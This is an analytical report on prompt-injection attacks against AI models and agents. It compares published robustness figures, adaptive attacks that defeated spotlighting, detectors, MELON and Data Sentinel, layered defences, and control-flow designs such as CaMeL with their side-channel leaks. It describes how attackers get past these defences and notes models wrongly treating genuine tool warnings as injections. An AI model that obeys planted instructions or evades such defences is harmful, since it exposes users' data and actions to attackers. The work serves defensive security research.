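Astra failed on indirect attacks about one-eighteenth as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, while GPT-6 Sol failed only about a quarter less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Luna did worse than GPT-5.6 Luna, failing 4.20% of the time against 2.94%. Yet in September OpenAI described both of the cheaper GPT-6 models as substantially more robust than their predecessors. Either the models or the test may have changed between the two documents. Either way, the label "GPT-6" is too broad to base a security decision on, because paying ChatGPT users get Sol and free users get Luna, and on the reported figures an indirect attack is at least thirteen times as likely to work on either as on Astra.

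The same model can score very differently on another kind of test. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task in an environment with no internet access but with a simulated message board full of instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs, Astra in none, and GPT-6 Sol in 11% of the runs in which it found the board. Neither 3.77% nor 52% is an estimate of everyday risk. The 52% comes from a test that OpenAI repeatedly revised to provoke bad behaviour.

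Training against planted instructions can also make a model too suspicious. 鲍 reports that OpenAI observed its newer models sometimes mistaking obstacles in a test for prompt injection. A genuine warning from a tool, such as a notice that the agent may not open a folder, is also an instruction from a low-ranking source. A model that learns to ignore all such instructions will ignore some warnings it should respect.

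The best evidence on Astra with production safeguards on comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. It used 1,810 attacks selected from its public contests earlier in the year. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI specifies that Astra had its safeguards on but not whether Sol did, so training may not account for the whole difference. The test was also static because the attacks were older than Astra, and an attacker who studied Astra could probably do better.

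OpenAI also tested dots, a product that runs Astra as an agent working continuously on a user's behalf, against an attacker that could adapt. An internal version of GPT-Red refined one malicious email at a time, using the agent's earlier responses and tool calls. It had information about the agent's tools and the policy on when the agent should ask the user for confirmation. None of its 2,638 attempts, divided among 100 separate chains, succeeded. In a second test, it sent 16,600 malicious emails mixed with twice as many harmless ones, and none of the malicious emails worked.

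These are strong results, but the true success rate may not be zero. Attempts within a chain resemble each other, so it is more cautious to count the 100 chains than the individual attempts, and 100 failures are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3% per chain. Human testers did find weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy in response. It judged that the remaining attacks were hard to reproduce and depended on extensive preparation or on users who had given the agent very broad instructions.

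### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Success rate of one attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra, indirect) | 2.1% | 19.0% | 87.8% |
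| 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect) | 31.9% | 97.9% | Almost 100% |

The Decoder also pointed out that if about 3.8% of attacks on GPT-5.6 succeed, an attacker who makes hundreds or thousands of attempts will get a sizable number through.

Real attempts are not independent, however. Anthropic reported that roughly 5 to 6% of attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 had succeeded after 100 adaptive attempts, well below the 9.5% that the formula gives for a single-attempt rate of 0.1%. Independent attempts with a success rate of 0.05 or 0.06% each could explain this result, but so could a single-attempt rate of 0.1% if some scenarios are much harder to attack than others.

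Suppose that in 92 of 100 scenarios the attack can never work, and that in the other eight each attempt succeeds 1.25% of the time. The average success rate per attempt across all scenarios is then 0.1%. After 100 attempts on each scenario, the attacker has broken into about 72% of the eight weak ones, or 5.7% of all 100. After 1,000 attempts, the attacker has broken into practically all eight, so the total stops at 8%, while the formula gives 63%.

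In general, for a given average success rate, any variation between scenarios lowers the expected share of scenarios breached after repeated attempts, because further attempts on an already breached scenario add nothing. An attacker who keeps rewording an idea that the model reliably recognises also wastes attempts. An adaptive attacker, by contrast, uses each failure to improve the next attempt, so the success rate may climb over time. The 5 to 6% for Opus 4.7 combines all of these effects, and the total alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

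The formula can be far off, as it was for an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6. For one type of agent that Anthropic tested, VentureBeat reports, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, the success rate would have reached 78.6% by about the eighth attempt and near certainty long before the 200th. The actual rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so many of the scenarios must have been much harder to attack than average. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%, which still means that a persistent attacker succeeded more than half the time. Anthropic published these figures in February 2026 and has released several stronger models since.

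Opus 4.6, which failed on nearly a fifth of first attempts in another setting, did much better in a public challenge that Willison describes. People tried to get an email agent running on the model to reveal a secret. The agent's prompt contained explicit rules against revealing credentials or running commands from emails, and after 6,000 attempts nobody had succeeded. The model's robustness clearly depended on the task, the prompt and the skill of the attackers, so a company has to test its own agent to know how robust it is.

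For someone who runs an email assistant, an attacker who makes one attempt on each of many people may be more worrying. If 0.21% of attempts succeed, then 10,000 emails to 10,000 different users produce 21 successes on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. But because the users all rely on the same model, the email might fail everywhere in most campaigns and work on a large share of users in a few. EchoLeak was probably an attack that would work on a large share of users.

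Willison thinks the training has made these attacks much harder, and the figures support him, but he still wouldn't recommend deploying a system in which a successful injection could do irreversible damage. A low rate of successful attacks is good enough for an assistant that drafts replies for the manager to check, but if the assistant can send out the price agreements unsupervised, a single success in 10,000 attempts may do more harm than all the time it has saved is worth.

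## Twelve published defences tested by adaptive attackers

An attack success rate of one in 10,000 is hard to interpret without knowing how hard the attackers tried. Researchers usually report a static test of a new defence, using attacks that predate it. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences adaptively, refining their attacks against each one. The original evaluations of most of the twelve had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

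The team included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one of the defences was a Google product, Model Armor. Zhan and colleagues had found the same problem on a smaller scale in a 2025 study cited in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026). Their adaptive attacks got past all eight defences they tried, each more than half the time.

### How the attackers worked

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power. Cryptographers have made the same assumption since the nineteenth century, because designs rarely stay secret. A defence can still count as secure if breaking it would take more computation than anyone has, but not if a day on a cluster of graphics processors would be enough.

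The study distinguishes three levels of access. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how any change to the input would affect the output. With black-box access to scores, the attacker can only send text, but sees the probability the model gives each possible next token. With black-box access to outputs alone, the attacker sees only the model's final response. A stranger who emails the purchasing manager's assistant usually sees even less, but could subscribe to the assistant and practise on it.

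All the attacks repeat one loop of proposing attack texts, scoring them and using the best to propose better ones. The four families of attack differ in what they optimise.

- Gradient attacks optimise individual tokens. A program calculates which substitutions would make a chosen harmful answer more probable, makes the best one and repeats.
- Reinforcement learning optimises the attacker, which is itself a language model. It gets five tries per session and sees the target's reply and a score after each. The scores then serve as rewards for training it further, as in the training of GPT-Red.
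- Search optimises a pool of attack texts and leaves the attacking model's weights alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites promising attempts, and another model rates from 1 to 10 how close each one came to the goal. The limit was 800 queries per scenario.
- People optimise by trial and error. More than 500 entered an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but did not know whether a defence was running.

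Gradient attacks are the standard method against image classifiers, but they are unreliable on text. The team used them on only one defence. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found that choosing text substitutions at random worked about as well as using gradients to choose them.

The search attacks and the competition used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works with simulated email, files, Slack messages and travel bookings. A program checks whether the attacker's action took place. Unless stated otherwise, the success rates below are the share of scenarios in which that action took place.

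### Defences in the prompt and in training

Spotlighting puts special markers between trusted and untrusted text and tells the model which text to focus on. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model on that request. In static tests, attack success rates against these defences were as low as 1%. The search attack raised them above 95% for both. Competitors produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

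The 1% figure overstates Spotlighting's effect because it comes from a test on MetaSecAlign 70B, which had already been trained against planted instructions. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static success rate was 28% with Spotlighting and 30% without it, so the markers did very little on that model even before anyone adapted an attack.

Many of the successful attacks presented the attacker's action as a step needed to finish the user's own task, so reminding the model of that task doesn't help against them.

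The third prompting defence, RPO, is meant to stop jailbreaks. Its developers used an optimisation program to find wording to add to the prompt so that the model refuses known attacks. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, reinforcement learning attacks got past RPO in 98% of cases and gradient attacks in 96%.

Three other defences train the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers, another defence against jailbreaks, failed on 100% of the HarmBench cases. StruQ trains a model to keep instructions separate from data. In its own test, an attack succeeds if the model outputs a fixed phrase instead of doing its task, and the reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded in every case the team tried. Most of these attacks imitated system-level messages, which fits the finding of Ye and colleagues that models rely more on how a text sounds than on its label. For MetaSecAlign,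 which is meant for agents, the reported success rate of AgentDojo's static attacks was 2%, but the search attack reached 96%.

Nasr and colleagues blame how these models were trained. The developers had computed the training attacks in advance, and the models learned to resist attacks like those. Researchers studying image classifiers had already found that training gives real robustness only if a program keeps generating new attacks against the current model during training, and then only against the type of attack it generates. OpenAI's training of GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red comes closer to that method.

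### Filters and secret checks

Filters leave the model unchanged and put a separate detector around it. Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Google has not published how the fourth detector, Model Armor, works. The search attack received each detector's verdict and confidence score as feedback. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, it beat PIGuard in 71% of scenarios and each of the other three in at least 90%.

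Many of the texts that got through read like ordinary office notes, as the EchoLeak email did. Making the filters stricter would further limit the agent's ordinary work, since two of them already cut the share of ordinary tasks it completed by almost half. The table shows the defences the team tested with the same search attack on AgentDojo. On GPT-5 Mini, the static success rate was 0% in every row.

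| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
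| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

Spotlighting cut the success rate of adaptive attacks on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, or about 22 fewer successes across the 80 scenarios. This contradicts the conclusion of Nasr and colleagues that prompting defences add no robustness, although their conclusion does hold for Gemini. They expect that a larger attack budget would raise success rates on GPT-5 Mini to those on the other models, which is plausible but untested.

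MELON, in the last row, and Data Sentinel both rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel gives a detector model a secret key and asks it to repeat the key while ignoring the incoming text. If the detector doesn't repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. The reinforcement-learning attacker found text that let the detector repeat the key but redefined the task for the main model. The main model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

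MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a neutral instruction to summarise the tool outputs. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, MELON attributes the call to the tool outputs, because the user's request was missing from the second run. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded in 76% of scenarios when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked. The rate rose to 95% once the attacker had read the paper and the code, because the attacker could then write planted instructions that take effect only when the user's real request is present.

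### Why static tests mislead

Defences for image classifiers failed in the same way a decade earlier. Researchers had found that tiny changes to a picture, often invisible to people, could make a classifier mislabel it. Leading conferences then published one defence after another, and other researchers regularly broke them with variants of known attacks. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting altered images. Nasr and colleagues think language model defences are tested less well than image defences were then, because most developers only reuse old lists of attacks or run a general-purpose attack program without adapting it.

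A static test shows whether a defence recognises a fixed set of attacks. Developers often train or tune defences on very similar attacks, so a good result may only mean that the defence has learned to recognise those. A system that handles nine familiar cases out of ten is useful in most of machine learning, but less so in security, because an attacker can look for the tenth case and use only that.

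Old attacks also stop working on new models whether or not a defence is present. GPT-5 Mini resisted every static attack with no defence, so even a defence that did nothing would have scored perfectly in a static test on that model. The search attack still broke the undefended model in 75% of scenarios.

An adaptive test can also mislead if it ends too soon. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) set an adaptive attacker against a chatbot with three secrets in its prompt. After 25 rounds of ten attacks each, the attacker had fully broken only the undefended version. In longer runs it broke all five of the single defences that relied on a model, the weakest after 39 rounds and the strongest after 277. Each time the attacker got almost nothing for many rounds and then nearly everything at once, so a tester who stopped early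 would have seen little sign that the defence could be broken.

Researchers working on image models had programs that reliably found a defence's weaknesses with little compute. For language models, people were still better than programs at this in 2025. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search attack succeeded in 69% and the human competitors, as a group, succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the competitors, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded. The best individual who attempted all 29 broke 75%.

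### How far the results reach

Few attackers get 800 tries at a company's assistant along with the detector's confidence scores, but most successful searches needed far fewer tries. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 46, depending on the defence. Attackers don't need special skills either. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a workshop paper, describes coding assistants such as Claude Code reading the code of Data Sentinel, MELON and a third defence, working out their hidden assumptions and writing attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%.

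An attacker's access to the target matters more than their budget. Hofer and colleagues optimised attacks on a small open model and then tried them on GPT-5, where the attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time. An attacker therefore needs to practise on the target itself or a close copy, and such access is easy to get for a commercial assistant.

The twelve defences can't be ranked by these rates, because Nasr and colleagues mostly kept each defence's original benchmark, and making StruQ's model print a phrase is much less serious than making an agent send a file. In the comparison with the search attack, human competitors broke every scenario, but fewer than 1% of their submissions worked on GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions worked with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it. This is weak evidence that Spotlighting does harm, since the two figures may come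 from different people and attacks.

All twelve defences belong to the instruction layer or the monitoring layer. Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any outside text, because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The study is therefore strong evidence against relying on a model or a classifier, but it provides no evidence against boundary controls. Progent, a boundary control, enforces rules on tool use from outside the model. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), Progent's developers ran their own adaptive attacks on it and reported attack success rates of roughly 0.5 to 4.2%.

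Developers of trained defences have started to run adaptive tests too. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) presents RETA, a defence trained on a wide range of successful rewordings. The most effective of six adaptive attacks succeeded 7.5% of the time on one small model and 5% on another. These figures need an outside test, because MetaSecAlign looked just as good, with a 2% attack success rate, until somebody else attacked it.

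### Several defences at once

Nasr and colleagues tested some pairs of defences by running the agent on MetaSecAlign and adding a second defence. The search attack had beaten MetaSecAlign alone in 96% of scenarios. It succeeded in 99% with Spotlighting added, 84% with MELON and 64% with PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues also write that stacking several detectors does not solve the problem, but they give no success rates for this. Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, tested three kinds of defence together. Gandalf is an online game run by the security company Lakera, in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password. For five weeks in late 2024, the team ran a version that randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three applications: a general chatbot, a summariser or a chatbot restricted to certain topics. The team collected 279,675 prompts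 from 15,448 players.

After two easy levels, players faced three defences in random order. One blocked messages that contained certain strings, such as "password", one used a further call to the same model to judge whether the user was malicious, and one was a long, strict system prompt. The final level combined all three and blocked a message if any of them flagged it. Everyone who reached it had beaten the three defences separately, yet only 2.9% of them won against the general chatbot, 6.3% against the summariser and 6.4% against the restricted chatbot. Some of the others gave up, so these figures understate what determined attackers could do, but the combination was still clearly much harder to beat than its parts.

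To find out why, the team submitted the last prompt from each session to all three defences. Only 14.5% of these attacks set off all three, and each defence caught some that the others missed. However, this was a static test, and many of the prompts came from players who faced a single defence. An attacker who faces all three will look for attacks that none of them catches.

Ending a session after three blocked messages stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past every defence, because some of those attackers' earlier messages had usually been blocked. The rule suits a chatbot, where one person keeps trying in one conversation. It suits an email assistant less well, because an attacker can write from a new address each time or practise elsewhere.

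Stricter settings also made the chatbot worse for ordinary users. It refused more legitimate requests when any one defence could block them, and the strict system prompt shortened answers and changed their content even when the chatbot refused nothing. The game covers only one kind of attack, a user extracting a password, on models that are now old.

Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for Swept AI, a company that sells testing tools, also tried combining all their model-based defences. Only 23 of 5,000 attacks caused a leak, and the worst leak scored 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each defence alone had eventually allowed a leak of 0.9 or more. When the team added a filter that blocked any answer containing text from the system prompt, nothing leaked.

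They conclude that only the output filter is reliable, but their scoring favours it. Both the filter and the scoring program looked for the secrets word for word. If the chatbot had given away a secret in altered form, the filter would have let it through and the program would not have counted it as a leak. Gandalf's players beat a similar check by asking for the password backwards.

In *DefenseComposer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on agents. They combined 13 defences in stacks of up to four, ran them on AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and wrote attacks tailored to three of the complete stacks. To see how much each stack contributed, they also ran the tailored attacks on an agent with no defences. The attack figures here are shares of attacked runs.

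| Stack | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Tailored attacks that succeeded | Same tailored attacks, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 13.3% | – | – |
| Markers around outside text, restricted tools | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8% | 18% |
| Check on each action, cleaning of tool results | 50% | 0.0% | 11% | 44% |
| Spotlighting, two cleaning tools, check on each action | 5% | 0.0% | 8% | 14% |

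The agent protected by the stack of four defences completed only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks, so the stack's perfect result against fixed attacks may only reflect how little the agent did. Against tailored attacks, the stack did no better than the pair in the first defended row, which barely reduced the agent's usefulness.

Chen and colleagues traced 30 of the 38 failed tasks to defences interfering with each other. In one combination, Spotlighting added its markers to a file's ID number, so the agent asked for a file that didn't exist. In another, a tool that paraphrases incoming text reworded a message that the user wanted sent exactly as written. Keeping a record of where each piece of cleaned text had come from raised the share of ordinary tasks completed with the four-defence stack from 5% to 35%, while the success rate of fixed attacks stayed at 0%.

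The tailored attacks were limited compared with those of Nasr and colleagues. Chen and colleagues also ran an automated search with only five attempts per task, on eight to ten tasks per stack, and still broke one task on each stack. A more persistent attacker would probably exceed the 8 to 11% success rate.

### Stronger attackers on current models

Models have improved a great deal since the twelve-defence study. In a contest that Gray Swan reported in March 2026, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and Dziemian (2026) writes in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that attacks succeeded against all of them. By autumn, attacks from that contest succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models, according to Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*.

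Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, doubted that this meant the problem was solved, and built a stronger attacker. It has 16 agents in eight teams, which share notes and their best results and get up to 320 attempts per scenario. In each of the 100 scenarios, the attacker's goal is a harmless tool call unrelated to the user's request, such as logging a blood pressure reading during a tutoring booking. The goals are harmless because a model that would follow other planted instructions may still refuse to steal a file if it recognises theft. With harmless goals, the test measures only whether the model ignores instructions in a tool's output.

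With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the agents succeeded in 34% of scenarios against Argon itself, 90% against Gemini 3.8 Flash and 99% against each of three open-weight models: Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Within 150 attempts per scenario, Argon succeeded against itself in 13% of scenarios, while three weaker Gemini models never succeeded against it. A model that passes today's adaptive tests may therefore fail once attackers have a better model, even if neither it nor its defences have changed.

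These tests ran with Google's protections outside the model switched off. In a smaller test, the team left them on and attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's cloud service, using 80 AgentDojo scenarios. An older public attack program succeeded in 2 scenarios, and the team's own attacker succeeded in 6. The team's attacker ran on GLM-5.3, a weaker model than Argon, and had only 25 queries per scenario, so 6 in 80 is more likely a minimum than a typical result.

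## CaMeL and the separation of control from untrusted data

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues assumed that planted text can fool any model that reads it, so they built CaMeL, an agent in which a fooled model can do little harm. They described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind. CaMeL belongs to the boundary layer because ordinary software decides which of the agent's tool calls may run.

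### Two models and an interpreter

In an ordinary agent, the same model reads outside text and decides what to do next. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting these jobs between two models. The planner receives the user's request and can call tools but never sees outside text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Software stores the quarantined model's answers in variables, so the planner can have a summary displayed to the user without reading it.

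The CaMeL paper pointed out a flaw in this pattern, which Willison (2025) accepts in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The quarantined model's answers still end up in tool calls. When the plan requires Bob's email address, a planted sentence can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead, and the software will then send Bob's document to the attacker.

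CaMeL keeps the two models and adds an interpreter between them.

1. The planner reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a program in a restricted version of Python, containing the tool calls that the task needs.
2. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. When a line depends on the meaning of outside text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which has to answer in a set format such as an email address.
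3. The interpreter attaches a record, called a capability, to every value. The record contains the value's sources and the people who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the records of the call's arguments against a policy for that tool. It then runs the call, refuses it or asks the user.

The records and policies are a form of information-flow control. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual rules for combining such labels. Anything computed from an untrusted input is itself untrusted. If R(a) is the set of people who may read a, then only people in both R(a) and R(b) may read anything computed from a and b. For example, only people who may read both of two files may read a summary of them.

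### The request about Bob's document

In the CaMeL paper's own example, a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the name of the document. From this request alone, the planner writes a program along these lines:

```
notes    = find_latest_meeting_notes()
name     = ask_quarantined_model("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
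address  = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

The program already contains every tool call the agent can make for this request, and no model has opened the notes yet.

If nobody has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model returns the right name and address. The interpreter records that both came from the notes, which other people can edit. It fetches the document and then applies the policy for sending email. Under the sort of policy Willison describes, the interpreter sends the email at once if the user already trusts the address, and otherwise asks the user to approve it.

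An attacker might add an instruction to the notes to send every file on the drive to an outside address. This attack fails because the quarantined model has no tools and the program has no line that sends the whole drive. An attacker who knows this will try to change a value that the program does use, such as Bob's address. The program then runs until its last line, where the new recipient fails the policy check because it is unfamiliar, and the interpreter prompts the user.

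Replacing the document's name is harder to stop. The recipient is still Bob, so a policy that checks only the recipient would let the agent send him the payroll. A better policy also checks whether Bob may read the attachment, but it would still let the agent send him the wrong file if he had permission to read it.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) define CaMeL's guarantee in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. An agent has control-flow integrity if its tool calls always follow a program that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. Untrusted data may determine which of the program's branches runs, but it cannot add a branch or a call. An agent is "CaMeL-secure" under a given set of policies if it has control-flow integrity and the policies apply to every tool call.

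If the set of policies is empty, only control-flow integrity remains, which does not prevent data theft. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), planted text makes the quarantined model copy private notes into a reply. The program then sends the reply as planned, so the notes leak without the attacker adding a call. Adding labels and a policy stops the leak, but because the reply always depends on the private notes, the policy blocks it even when there is no attack.

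The guarantee also depends on several assumptions. The user's request has to be trustworthy, because the planner reads all of it, including any text the user pastes in from a stranger. The tools have to work as described. The software has to label data correctly when it enters the system, and the interpreter has to track that data afterwards.

Finally, CaMeL depends on good policies. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users must specify and maintain them, and that people who have to approve too many actions stop reading the requests. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adds that writing policies takes expert knowledge and that there is no automatic way to derive them. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, writes that he struggles to think through such policies himself.

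*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) defines a stricter theoretical guarantee called noninterference, which Peters-Gill and colleagues apply to agents. Roughly, a change in untrusted input must not alter the probability of any action or output an observer can see. CaMeL doesn't meet this standard, and most useful agents couldn't. If the purchasing manager asks the assistant to accept a supplier's offer when the price is below a limit and decline it otherwise, the supplier's email has to affect what the assistant does.

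### Leaks that the labels miss

Information can also leak through side channels, such as the number or timing of an agent's actions. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, CaMeL's developers demonstrated two working side channels against their own system and discussed a third, based on timing, that their implementation mitigates.

One of the working channels uses indirect dependence. Suppose a program opens a public web page once for every overdue invoice. Each request is harmless and the policy allows it, but whoever runs the page can count the requests and learn the number of overdue invoices. The other channel uses errors. If a program stops only when a confidential value meets some condition, anyone who can tell whether it stopped learns one bit about that value.

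*The LLMbda Calculus* identifies two further problems, which Peters-Gill and colleagues summarise. First, CaMeL's interpreter can miss a dependence when a line does not run. For example, a program might set "send reminder" to yes, then change it to no if an email reports that the customer has paid. If the email doesn't report this, the line that changes the value never runs, so the value keeps its trusted label even though the email determined it. Second, CaMeL reruns programs that fail, and because a failure can depend on a policy check, repeated failures can also reveal information.

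CaMeL has a STRICT mode that addresses the first kind of leak by making a value's label also reflect the conditions that led to it. More values then carry restrictive labels, so the interpreter will probably block more legitimate calls or prompt the user about them. Most of these channels reveal only a count or a single bit at a time, so they are much less useful to an attacker than an agent that will email a whole file. They matter most when a single bit is valuable, such as whether a merger is going ahead.

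### Results on AgentDojo

CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Nasr and colleagues later used for their search attacks. AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has four simulated environments and pairs each user task with every attacker goal in the same environment.

| Environment | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
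| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In one pair of tasks, the user asks how many appointments there are today, while planted text contains an instruction to send the attacker a security code. Besides the attack success rate, the benchmark has two measures of usefulness. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which it completes the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted. Ordinary programs check the results, because planted text that fools the agent might also fool a model acting as judge.

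Published figures for CaMeL differ partly because its paper was revised. The first version, from March 2025, reported that CaMeL solved 67% of tasks, and Tallam and Miller (2025) still quote that figure in *Operationalizing CaMeL*. The June version reported 77%, against 84% for an undefended agent. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* describes the 77% and 84% as results under attack with OpenAI's o3 model, and reports token use of 2.82 times for input and 2.73 times for output. The 67% from the first version is therefore not comparable with the 84%.

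Developers of two competing systems have since rerun CaMeL, and in their tests it completed far fewer tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) used CaMeL's released code through an adapter, and *Kairos* (2026) ran CaMeL with its security policies enabled. Both also tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules.

| Share of tasks completed | No defence | CaMeL | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL paper, first version | – | 67% | – |
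| CaMeL paper, revised version | 84% | 77% | – |
| *SecureClaw*, no attack | – | 29.9% | 60.8% |
| *Kairos*, no attack | 87.0% | 40.4% | 82.1% |

CaMeL was the most secure system in both reruns. No attack succeeded against it in *SecureClaw*'s 629 cases, compared with 3.8% against Progent. In *Kairos*, 0.4% of attacks succeeded against CaMeL and 5.4% against Progent. But in *Kairos*, adding CaMeL left the agent able to do less than half of what it could do before.

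The original result and the reruns may both be accurate for their own conditions. CaMeL needs a planner that writes good programs, so a weak model hurts its performance more than that of other designs. It also needs exact descriptions of what each tool returns, because the planner writes code to handle results it never sees. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add these descriptions before CaMeL worked reasonably well, so a rerun without them would understate its performance.

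In their own more recent tests on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents, running every agent under CaMeL lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points. The agents had no security policies, and adding them would probably have lowered success further. Most failures happened because the need for an extra step became clear only after a tool had returned its result, when the program could no longer change.

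AgentDojo is a fairly easy test for a system that plans ahead. Foerster and colleagues found that CaMeL's programs for it average only 4.9 tool calls. On *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more changeable tasks, every defence tested with GPT-4o lost a large share of its usefulness. AgentDojo's workspace environment has also grown to 14 attacker goals, bringing the benchmark's total to 949 pairs of user task and attacker goal, so results from different years may not cover the same cases.

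### What related designs enforce

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES for tasks that nobody can fully plan in advance. If a user asks an agent to complete today's items on a to-do list, the right tool calls depend on the list. FIDES therefore lets the planner choose one step at a time. When a tool returns data that would make the conversation untrusted or confidential, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.

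The planner can then have a quarantined model extract a limited answer, or it can open the variable. If it opens untrusted data, the whole conversation becomes untrusted, and the policy may then block actions such as sending email outside the company. FIDES can therefore do more kinds of task than a fixed program, but it relies more on its policies. With suitable policies it stopped every attack in AgentDojo, but practical attacks succeeded when there were no policy checks. Under the same kind of policy enforcement, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used o1.

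FIDES also makes compromises. It doesn't track secrets that influence which step comes next, according to *The LLMbda Calculus*. It has an option to let very small answers, such as yes or no, past a policy because they carry little information. Costa and colleagues left this option off in their tests.

| Design | What the software enforces | What still depends on a model |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The program's tool calls, and policies on where each value may go | The values that the quarantined model extracts |
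| FIDES | Policies on trust and confidentiality at each step | The choice of the next step |
| Progent | Rules on which tools may run and with which arguments | The rules themselves, when a model writes them |
| DRIFT | A planned sequence of calls and a checklist for their arguments | The decision whether to allow a departure from the plan |

Progent is easier to adopt than CaMeL or FIDES because it can sit between an existing agent and its tools. But it checks a call's arguments without recording where they came from. If the rules allow an email to Bob, Progent cannot tell whether a sentence in that email came from the user or from planted text.

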